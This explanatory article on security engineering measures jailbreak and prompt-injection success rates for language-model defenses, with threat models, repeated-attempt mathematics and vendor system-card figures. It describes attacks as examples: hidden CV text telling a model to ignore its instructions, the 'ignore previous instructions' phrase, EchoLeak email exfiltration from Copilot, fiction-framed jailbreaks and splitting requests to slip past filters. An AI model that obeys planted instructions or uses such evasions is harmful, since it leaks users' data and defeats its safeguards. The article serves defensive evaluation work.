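# Security engineering for defenses that fail some of the time

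## What it means for a defense to fail at a rate

Security engineering is the design of systems that keep working as intended while someone tries to make them fail. The field has usually treated a weakness as a mistake that someone can find and repair, after which the attack stops working. But a probabilistic defense stops an attack with some probability below one, and nobody can list all of its failures and fix them.

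Most defenses of this kind contain a machine-learned component, which learned its behavior from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Spam filters and face recognition are familiar examples. Much of the recent measurement concerns defenses for large language models and for agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a web browser or an email account. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them, and both measures work most of the time.

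### Flaws with and without a patch

A missing bounds check is a typical flaw of the older kind. A program reserves 64 bytes of memory for a user's name and copies in whatever the user sends. If an attacker sends 200 bytes, the extra bytes overwrite neighboring memory, and by choosing them well the attacker can make the machine run them as commands. The fix is a line of code that rejects any name longer than 64 bytes. After that, no name can overflow the reserved memory, and a reviewer can see why by reading the line.

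*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, starts from another classical flaw, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, the attacker types database commands into a web form that expects, say, a surname, and a badly written program pastes them into its query. Parameterized queries prevent this by keeping the user's text separate from the command, so the database can never interpret the text as an instruction.

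Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but it has no equivalent of the parameterized query. Suppose a recruiter's system gives a language model an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV. If the candidate has added hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, the model may comply. It receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, from which it predicts the next token, and nothing in that process ensures that only the recruiter's text is treated as instructions. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, gave the same diagnosis in a conference talk in June 2026. Both arguments depend on the architecture of current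 models and would not apply to a design that enforced a boundary between instructions and data.

Developers can patch individual attacks, for example by blocking the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways. Training on known attacks generalizes further than a list of phrases but still leaves gaps. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that image classifiers have had a comparable weakness for a decade, and that it remains largely unsolved despite considerable work. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also cites a theoretical result in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that as long as a model has any probability of an unwanted behavior, some prompt exists that will trigger it. The result does not establish how long an attacker needs to find that prompt, and a leaky defense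 is useful mostly because it lengthens the search. NIST similarly argues for testing because it can close off enough routes to put an attack beyond the effort or skill of many would-be attackers.

### Basic terms

- A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Example: a model refuses to explain how to build a weapon, the user asks for the same explanation as a scene in a science-fiction story, and the model writes it.
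- Prompt injection is an attack through instructions that someone other than the user has planted in content the model reads. Example: an incoming email tells the assistant that summarizes it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. (NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and also uses the wider term for attacks by the user.)
- A red team consists of people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf to find and measure its weaknesses. Example: a bank pays testers to spend a week trying to make its chatbot reveal account data.
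- A classifier safeguard is a separate model that inspects inputs, outputs or actions and blocks those it judges harmful. Example: a filter checks each answer before the user sees it and withholds one that contains a recipe for nerve gas. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly blocks, such as a chemistry student's homework.
- An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defense and changes the attack in response. Example: after the filter blocks a request, the attacker splits it into four innocent-looking questions.
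- The attack success rate is the share of attacks in a stated test that reach their goal. Example: a tester sends 200 jailbreaks, six work, and the rate is 3 percent.

The words "in a stated test" matter because the same results can yield very different rates. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and exactly one attempt succeeds for 25 of the requests. The attempt-level rate, successful attempts divided by all attempts, is 25 in 5,000, or 0.5 percent. The scenario-level rate, the share of requests with at least one successful attempt, is 25 in 50, or 50 percent.

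*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability is defined only for a particular threat model, which in the paper consists of a definition of success, a distribution of harmful goals from which the test samples, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Changing only the definition of success can move the rate from nearly 100 percent to nearly zero. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and gave them to three small models. The success rate was 96.0 percent when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7 percent when another language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. They reviewed 50 answers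 from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The word "probabilistic" covers two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of further data would improve on a forecast of 50 percent heads. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it.

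Language model software draws each token at random from a weighted list of candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. The model can therefore refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. Nguyen and colleagues gave 50 harmful requests, without rewording or jailbreaks, to Llama 2, a small model that Meta released in 2023. When they collected one answer per request, none succeeded. They then collected 100 answers per request at their software's default temperature. The judging model found at least one successful answer for half of the requests, while the researchers' own informal reading put the figure at 42 percent. They suggest that this kind of safety training makes harmful answers less likely but does not rule them out. They also acknowledge that some of the extra successes may be incoherent text that the judge misclassified.

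Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured the same effect in four open models, also small. Each model received 876 harmful prompts under 20 settings, combining four temperatures with five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts changed label at least once among refusal, partial answer and compliance. Even at temperature zero, where the software should always take the likeliest token, 5 to 12 percent changed label, partly because of rounding differences in the hardware and partly because the judge labeled responses inconsistently. Some of the changes were mild, and counting partial answers as refusals lowers the average share of prompts that change label from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. Beyer and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier models, too, gave way to a fixed prompt after enough samples.

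Not knowing how untested inputs behave is different from a defense failing at random. A language model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, and a red team tests only a tiny fraction of them. Some of the untested inputs get past the defense, perhaps every time, and the tester does not know which. Chance affects only whether someone finds them.

Two imaginary filters show why the difference matters. A random filter lets any attack through one time in a hundred. A fixed filter always lets through one phrasing in a hundred and always blocks the others. Sending 1,000 different phrasings once each would produce about ten successes against either filter, a rate of 1 percent. An attacker facing the random filter needs about a hundred tries for every success, no matter how many times they have already succeeded. Repeating a blocked phrasing never works against the fixed filter, but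 an attacker who tries about a hundred phrasings will probably find one that works every time, and can sell it. If the defender learns of that phrasing, they can block it.

Real systems mix the two. Larsen saw at least one compliant answer in 454 of the 3,504 prompt-model pairs in the design. For the median pair among those 454, an attacker who kept asking could expect to succeed in two queries. The other pairs, about 87 percent, yielded no compliant answer in 20 tries, so an average over all pairs describes hardly any individual prompt. The instability also clustered by subject. In one model, nearly nine in ten copyright-related requests had unstable outcomes, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. The average can also stay about the same while the mixture changes. In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature left the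 average success rate on a single try mostly flat, except at the highest settings, while the success probabilities of individual prompts spread out widely.

An attacker can exploit random failures by repeating an attack, and consistent but unknown failures by searching for the inputs that cause them, and will usually do both. The chance of success stays the same between attempts only when failures are random. Searching changes it, because the attacker learns from each failure and keeps each attack that works. A defender who treats a measured failure rate as the chance of failure on every attempt, and multiplies to get the odds over many attempts, is assuming that failures are random, often without evidence.

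### Rates that security already accepts

Security already relies on defenses that fail at some rate, including cryptography, biometric login and spam filtering. Each has supporting measures that make its failure rate tolerable.

ML-KEM, which NIST standardized in 2024, is a method by which two computers agree on a secret key over an open network. It sometimes fails, leaving the two computers with different keys. PQShield (2026), a cryptography company that evaluated the scheme for the Japanese government's CRYPTREC project, puts the failure rate between 2<sup>-139</sup> and 2<sup>-174</sup>, depending on the version. Even at the higher rate, a trillion ordinary exchanges a second for ten billion years would have about one chance in two trillion of producing a single failure, so no feasible number of tries makes one likely. An attacker who wants to break the scheme rather than wait for a failure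 faces a mathematical problem called Module Learning with Errors, which involves recovering hidden numbers from equations that contain small random errors. NIST's page for the standard describes ML-KEM as believed secure even against an adversary with a quantum computer. That belief depends on how hard the problem is thought to be, and new algorithms can weaken it. But cryptographers know exactly which problem to attack, and they can publish what they find.

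Biometric login is closer to a learned defense, since a fingerprint or face matcher compares noisy measurements and will sometimes accept the wrong person. NIST's current digital identity guidelines limit these false matches to one in 10,000 for every demographic group. After five consecutive failures, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 it must disable biometric login. (The limits are 10 and 100 for systems that can detect fakes such as a photograph or a molded finger.) At a rate of one in 10,000, an impostor who makes 50 attempts has at most a 0.5% chance of a false match. Even a false match would not be enough to log in, because the guidelines allow biometrics only together with a physical device that the owner holds.

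The failure rate depends on how much effort the attacker makes. The figure of one in 10,000 applies only to a "zero-effort" impostor, who simply presents his or her own face or finger. For impostors who bring a fake, the same guidelines recommend that tests show an acceptance rate below 7 percent, a limit 700 times as high.

Some spam reaches every inbox, and senders constantly reword their messages to get past filters. People don't usually regard the filter as broken, because a missed message usually takes only a second or two to deal with. Blocking a genuine message can do more harm, so operators accept some misses to keep false positives down. Misses are much less tolerable when they can do serious harm, as when a message persuades an employee to wire money abroad.

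A learned defense around a language model usually lacks most of these supports. Its measured failure rates tend to be in percents or fractions of a percent, so a script that makes a few thousand tries can succeed. It doesn't rest on a computationally hard problem. According to NIST, cryptographic algorithms can have formal proofs of security under stated conditions, but widely used machine-learning algorithms have none, so developers adopt most protections because they appear to work. Lockouts are also harder to run, because a failed jailbreak can look like a clumsy or curious question, while a failed login is unmistakable. The attacker can also open another account or practice on a model that anyone may download. A chatbot's refusal has no second factor to back it up unless somebody builds one.

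Designers can restore some of this. NIST lists query limits and action against malicious users among the possible measures. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. But designers often cannot choose how much harm a missed attack does. A customer-service bot tricked into swearing does roughly as little harm as a spam filter that lets a message through. A miss could do much more harm when an agent can make payments or a model could help with a biological weapon, and for such cases some security practitioners regard a defense that stops 99 percent of attacks as a failing one.

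A success rate is therefore not enough to judge whether a system is safe to use. The system's owner also has to describe the attacker, including how many tries the attacker gets and what the attacker learns from each one. The owner has to work out what they can conclude from the tests about untested inputs. Someone also has to decide how much failure is tolerable, given the harm one failure would do.

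## Describing the attacker when success is a matter of probability

A threat model describes what a system's owner wants to protect and from whom. A classical threat model mainly lists what an attacker can reach, such as open network ports, user accounts and the data behind them. For a flaw like the missing bounds check, that list is mostly enough to determine who can exploit it, because an attacker needs only a way to send the program a long name.

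Suppose an assistant can read a user's mail, open the user's files and send messages. Anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of the assistant's language model, and the model can open a contract and send it to a stranger. A classical threat model would record this route as open, and such routes have existed in real products. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that came to light in mid-2025. An email with hidden text could make Copilot send out confidential data without the user clicking on anything.

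The owner also needs to know how often the open route works. The model ignores most planted instructions, and its chance of following one depends on what the attacker wants, since a request for tomorrow's meeting times may look more ordinary than a request for the payroll file. It also depends on the attack budget, which is the attempts, time, money, access and feedback available to the attacker. Someone who knows the filter's rules can write around them, and someone who sees how an email failed can improve the next one. The owner has to decide what counts as success, for instance whether a leaked file name is enough. An email that works on one user in a thousand is unlikely to work on a particular person, but if it is sent to several thousand users, it will probably work on at least one.

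### The probabilistic threat model

Chouldechova and colleagues require any attack success rate to come with what they call a probabilistic threat model, which covers most of these dependencies. They define it formally for jailbreaks. The success criterion *s* assigns 1 to a response *R* if it is an undesirable answer to the harmful request *P*, and 0 otherwise. The goal distribution *D* weights each harmful request. The conditions *C* cover the attacker's resources and information, including whether the attacker can develop the attack on the target itself or only on another model.

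An aggregation rule then fixes how the results of single attempts combine into one result per goal. If the attacker gets one response to each request, the quantity to estimate is

α<sub>1</sub> = Pr[*s*(*R*, *P*) = 1],

where *P* comes from *D* and *R* is the system's response. If the attacker gets *K* responses and needs only one of them to succeed, it is

α<sub>K</sub> = Pr[*s*(*R*<sub>1</sub>, *P*) = 1 or … or *s*(*R*<sub>K</sub>, *P*) = 1].

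Both are attack success probabilities for the same system, but under fixed conditions α<sub>K</sub> cannot decrease as *K* increases. A tester cannot observe either directly, so in practice they use a judge, often another language model, in place of *s* and a finite list of requests in place of *D*.

The definition describes attacks on a single system. If a product has many users, its owner also has to state how many of them the attacker targets and how to combine the results across them.

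### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons are between attack success rates that measure different things. One example is a study in which Huang and colleagues tested two jailbreak methods on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Their new method, generation exploitation, succeeded on 89 percent of harmful requests, and an established method, GCG, succeeded on 31 percent. Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

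GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when the attacker adds it to a request. Huang and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps per request, then collected one response using the final string. Generation exploitation instead changes settings such as the temperature. For each request, they collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge decided whether it was a success. The 89 percent is therefore close to an α<sub>392</sub>, while the 31 percent is an α<sub>1</sub>. If the model answers a request harmfully once in a hundred tries, 392 tries would produce at least one harmful answer about 98 percent of the time.

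Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A fairer comparison would also have given GCG 392 tries, for instance by using the strings from 392 of its 500 search steps.

Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how often repetition alone succeeds. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per request, and the best method succeeded on 88 percent of requests against the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same model the 160 requests that Chu's team had published, 50 times each, at a very high temperature and without any jailbreak. At least one response succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. The five-point gap means little because the two teams used different judges, but a jailbreak that needs 50 tries should at least succeed more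 often than 50 repetitions of the plain request.

Comparing two rates can mislead, even if they use the same aggregation rule, when the test measures the wrong thing. Some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, such as a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

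Judges introduce another error. If a judge recognizes a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures as successes, then the rate it reports for single tries will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies about 80 percent of the responses from each correctly. On the first system, it labels 90 percent of the successful attacks and 30 percent of the failed ones as successful, so the measured success rate is 60 percent. On the second, it labels 76 percent of the successful attacks and 16 percent of the failed ones as successful, so the measured rate is 46 percent. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

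These are case studies, and Chouldechova and colleagues do not estimate what share of published comparisons fail in this way. In their literature review, they found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from the released code. When they do, readers cannot tell whether two figures are comparable. These problems do not affect red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure, since one real example is informative without a rate.

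### How OpenAI and Anthropic report prompt injection

AI companies also report their results in different units. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) is a system card, a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards, for the models that ChatGPT now runs on. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 percent when users tried to override its standing instructions and 97.13 percent against indirect prompt injection, which arrives in emails and other outside content.

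OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) specifies the defender's success rate, averaged per query, as the measure for the same kind of test on a more capable model. The attacks come from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to send a prompt, observe the target's response and try again.

Anthropic has reported attack success rates by number of attempts. SuperAlign, a website on AI security, reproduces Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which has since been superseded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 percent with 200. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, with or without the safeguards.

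A buyer cannot use OpenAI's 97.13 percent and Anthropic's 57.1 percent to tell which company's model resists prompt injection better. OpenAI's figure measures how often the model defended against a query, while Anthropic's measures how often attacks succeeded after many attempts. The attackers, tasks and safeguards also differ. The buyer cannot convert one figure into the other without knowing whether the successful attacks cluster in a few scenarios or spread over all of them.

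The choice of test and unit also affects how much progress a developer appears to have made. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, first with GPT-Red and then with 1,810 attacks from an arena run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. The second test estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts.

| Share of attacks that succeed | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
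|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, per query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Failures fell by a factor of 18 on the per-query measure and by a factor of three on the other. The attacks also differed, so the difference in units may explain only part of the gap.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update of GPT-5.6 Sol, reports that the model scored a perfect 1.000 on a test of known injection attacks in connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI has since retired the test because recent models all do too well on it.

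For jailbreaks, OpenAI publishes a more useful format, a curve that plots the defender's success against the number of attempts the attacker makes. The model succeeds at *n* attempts only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all *n*. Readers can choose the number of attempts they expect from their own attackers. The curve is less reliable when that number is high because, as OpenAI points out, the grader must also judge every attempt correctly, and a single false alarm can make a successful defense count as a failure.

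### Effort to breach and attack potential

The idea that security depends on how hard someone attacks is much older than language models. Reliability engineers describe a machine by its time to failure. For example, a pump might run for 10,000 hours on average before it breaks. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues asked whether security could have a similar measure. Security ratings at the time mostly reflected the safeguards in a system's design and did not predict how often attackers would get in.

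Time is a poor measure of how well a system resists attack, because a system that nobody attacks can go for years without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring effort instead. The effort an attacker spends before a breach varies, so it has a probability distribution, just as a pump's time to failure does. An owner who knew that distribution could state the chance that the system withstands a given amount of effort. They presented the idea as tentative. One difficulty is that effort combines hours, skill and money, which do not add up to a single number.

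In *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior* (1997), Jonsson and Olovsson measured the working time between breaches in experiments where students attacked a university computer system. While the students were using standard methods, this time roughly followed an exponential distribution, as it would if the chance of success per hour were constant.

Part of the effort of attacking a language model is easy to count, because each query is an attempt and has a price. But the count leaves out the skill and computing power that went into writing the attack, so 200 emails from GPT-Red represent far more effort than 200 from an amateur.

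Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, evaluators rate the effort an attack requires, called attack potential, by giving points for five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. For example, an attack that requires two weeks (2 points), an expert (6), restricted design information (3), easy access (1) and standard equipment (0) scores 12, which is in the "enhanced-basic" band of 10 to 13. An attack that scores 25 or more is "beyond high".

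The five factors make a good checklist for the conditions in a probabilistic threat model, but they leave out the chance that an attempt works and the number of targets. The scale suits attacks that work reliably once somebody has developed them. A published jailbreak that works one time in 50 fits it poorly, because a beginner can copy the text in a minute and keep pasting it.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes bringing the success rate into penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system and document how they did it. Such tests traditionally look for compromised resources, such as a stolen password or control of a server. The paper would also count cases where an attacker gets a learned model to act against the system's purpose. In the paper's example, an assistant sorts security alerts for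 a company. Without breaking into anything, an attacker plants text that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident, so no human analyst sees it.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues would count a model error only if there is an explicit threat model, a feasible path for the attacker and a violated objective. Because the same attack may work on one occasion and fail on the next, they want test reports to give its success rate, or the conditions for reproducing it, together with the attacker's capability and the operational impact. The owner can then weigh likelihood and consequence together. If one attack makes the mail assistant misfile newsletters one time in ten, and another makes it forward the payroll file one time in a thousand, the owner should probably fix the second one first, even though it succeeds less often.

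### Two attackers against a mail assistant

Suppose 100,000 people use the mail assistant. It reads every incoming email, can open any of the user's files and can send messages without asking first. The developer has trained its model to ignore planted instructions, and a classifier scans incoming mail. The table gives the threat model for two attackers, using invented figures. The persistent attacker targets one executive, while the mass mailer will take whatever they can get from any user.

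| | Persistent attacker | Mass mailer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The draft of a merger agreement | Passwords or bank details |
| Criterion of success | The assistant sends the draft, or the price in it, to an address the attacker controls | The assistant sends the attacker at least one working password or account number |
| Attempts | 200 emails over three months | One identical email to each user, all within an hour |
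| Time and money | Three months of skilled work and a few thousand dollars | Two days of work and a few hundred dollars |
| Access | Email to the executive, plus the attacker's own account with the assistant | Email to all users |
| Knowledge | Public documentation, and the executive's colleagues and projects, but not the classifier's settings | Public documentation, but nothing about individual users |
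| Feedback | From the executive's mailbox, only replies; from the attacker's own account, everything a user can see | None until all the emails are out |
| Targets | 1 | 100,000 |
| Aggregation | Whether at least one email succeeds | How many users lose data |

For the persistent attacker, the owner needs to know the chance that at least one of the 200 emails works. An average rate from a test with fixed emails would probably understate that chance, because this attacker learns from failures. The attacker's practice on their own account may matter even more than the 200 emails. A limit on incoming mail does not stop these attempts, because they never reach the executive's mailbox.

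For the mass mailer, the owner needs to estimate the number of victims. If each email had a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, about 100 users would lose data on average. The actual number could be far from that, because every user receives the same text and relies on the same model, so the text may work on thousands of them or on nobody.

OpenAI has run tests that resemble both attacks. In September 2026 it launched dots, always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra that handle email and use connected tools. Before each test, OpenAI gave an internal version of GPT-Red descriptions of the agent's tools and the policy on when the agent must ask the user for confirmation, which is more than most outsiders would know.

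The test closest to the mass mailer delivered 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks, in each of 100 runs. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. But the test sent each agent many attacks, whereas the mass mailer sends one email to each of many users with different files and habits.

For the persistent attack, GPT-Red repeatedly refined a single email, using the agent's responses and tool calls as feedback. Each new version went to a fresh agent that had not seen the earlier ones. None of the 2,638 attempts across 100 such chains succeeded. An outsider would see much less after each failure, but the chains averaged only about 26 attempts, compared with the 200 in the table. Human testers did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and confirmation, and OpenAI changed the confirmation policy in response. OpenAI reports that the remaining attacks typically need considerable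 setup, along with either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several channels.

The programmer Simon Willison describes a public challenge to make a mail-reading assistant leak a secret. Its model, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. Nobody got the secret in 6,000 attempts, which cost $500 in model usage and led Google to suspend the assistant's account for receiving too much mail. When the same model operated a computer without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded in 78.6 percent of Anthropic's 200-attempt tests. The attackers, goals and tools all differed, so neither result can be used in place of the other. Willison takes the challenge as a sign that developers have made prompt injection much harder, but he still advises against deploying a system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage.

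## How repeated attempts add up

The persistent attacker against the mail assistant sends 200 emails and needs only one of them to work. Suppose each email succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001, whatever happened to the others. One email fails with probability 1 − *p*, two both fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, and *N* all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

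1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>,

which comes to about 18 percent for 200 emails.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. While the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is small, it is close to *N* × *p*, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles the risk. The chance reaches about 63 percent after 1/*p* attempts, then rises more and more slowly toward 100 percent. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 90 attempts at *p* = 0.01 have about a 60 percent chance of success. The risk grows even though the defense is as strong on the last attempt as on the first. Reducing *p* to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. A 90 percent chance takes 230 attempts at *p* = 0.01 and about 2,300 at *p* = 0.001, which is still not many for a script.

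The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every attempt. Differences between targets can make its result badly wrong, even if the attacker learns nothing between attempts.

### Easy and hard targets

In November 2025 Anthropic reported how often prompt injections from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's chart, which Willison (2025) transcribes in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, shows that attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. These attacks were unusually strong, because thousands of red teamers had refined them in a public arena and Gray Swan had picked those that worked on several models.

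With *p* = 0.047, the formula predicts that attacks will succeed in 38 percent of scenarios within ten attempts and 99 percent within a hundred. The first figure is only slightly too high, but the second is far too high, because the defenses still held in more than a third of scenarios after a hundred attempts.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are easier to break than others. If 37 of every 100 scenarios can never be broken, and each attempt at any of the other 63 succeeds with probability 7.5 percent, then a single attempt succeeds 4.7 percent of the time on average. Ten attempts break 34 of the 100 scenarios, and a hundred attempts break practically all of the 63. These numbers are invented, but they match all three of Anthropic's figures to within a percentage point. Any other mixture of easy and hard scenarios would also fall short of the formula, because further attempts at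 a scenario that has already been broken add nothing to the count.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 shows this unevenness. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54 percent) succeeded, all in one scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.54 percent chance, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios. In a coding test with 40 scenarios, a similar 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded, but the successes were spread over 13 scenarios. Both results are for the model with extended thinking and no extra safeguards. The model would seem equally safe in both settings if judged only by the attempt-level rates.

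For Opus 5, Anthropic also used a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on the old one. The table compares results from this benchmark, and some from earlier models, with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. The Opus 4.6 figures are from the preceding section and were also reported by VentureBeat.

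| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

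The formula predicts a higher rate than was measured in every row. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker could refine the attack between attempts, which should have raised the measured rate. The differences between scenarios must have been large enough to outweigh this effect.

Fifteen attempts against Opus 5 succeeded less often than a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is not quite even, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through public services that may have had some. The fall from 4.7 percent for Opus 4.5 to 0.2 percent for Opus 5 also reflects both a better model and a change of benchmark. Anthropic later described another model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust on the newer benchmark. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier takes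 the results as a sign that specific cases of prompt injection can be blocked much better than before, but holds that preventing it in general is impossible.

An attack success rate of 2.0 percent across 28 scenarios could come from a single weak scenario where attacks succeed about half the time. Further attempts would then soon stop helping the attacker. The same rate could also come from a small weakness in all 28 scenarios, in which case a few hundred attempts would break most of them.

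### A model of uneven difficulty

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to forecast the success rate for many attempts from a test with few. They give each target, in their case a harmful request, its own success probability θ, which stays the same from one attempt to the next. Across targets, they assume that θ follows a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with a height proportional to

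θ<sup>α−1</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>β−1</sup>.

The parameters α and β set the curve's shape. (This α is unrelated to the success probability α<sub>K</sub> in the preceding section.) When α is below 1, as Feng and colleagues often found, the curve rises steeply as it approaches zero, so a large share of the targets are very hard to break.

A target with success probability θ survives *N* attempts with probability (1 − θ)<sup>N</sup>. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of targets still unbroken,

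Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *N*) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *N*)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large *N* the expression is close to a constant times *N*<sup>−α</sup>. The reason is that after *N* attempts, most targets with θ well above 1/*N* have given way, and most of those with θ well below 1/*N* have not. In a Beta distribution, the share of targets below 1/*N* shrinks in proportion to *N*<sup>−α</sup>.

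So each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 10<sup>−α</sup>. Under the independence formula, every additional attempt multiplies that share by a constant factor, so the predicted chance of a break approaches certainty much faster.

To make a forecast, a tester attacks every target *n* times, counts the successes on each and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. Feng and colleagues then start from the success rate that the tester measured at *n* attempts, ASR(*n*), and extend it to *N*:

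ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)<sup>α</sup>.

They call this the anchored estimator. The constant cancels out, so the estimator doesn't need β. Starting from a measured rate also partly corrects for the mismatch between the real targets and a Beta distribution.

For Opus 4.5, the share of scenarios left unbroken fell from 66.4 percent after ten attempts to 37.0 percent after a hundred. If this share follows *N*<sup>−α</sup>, then α is the base-10 logarithm of 66.4/37.0, or about 0.25, and about 21 percent of scenarios would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. Breaking 95 percent would take more than 250,000 attempts, whereas the independence formula predicts only 63.

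This is an illustration, not a forecast. Here α comes from two published averages, whereas Feng and colleagues estimate it from the counts for each target. No single Beta distribution fits all three of Anthropic's figures. One that matches the rates at one and a hundred attempts gives about 28 percent at ten, but the measured rate was 33.6 percent. The invented mixture with 37 unbreakable scenarios fits better, and it predicts that the rate will stay at 63 percent however long the attacker continues. The published averages are not enough to tell whether 1,000 attempts would break 63 or 79 percent of the scenarios. To find out, a tester would have to keep attacking the scenarios that survived the first hundred attempts.

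Feng and colleagues extend their model to allow for a share π of targets with θ = 0, for instance because a filter always blocks them. The success rate then levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 1.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Feng and colleagues tested the estimator on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. They paired three jailbreak methods with two target models (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, for 12 combinations. For each, they used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

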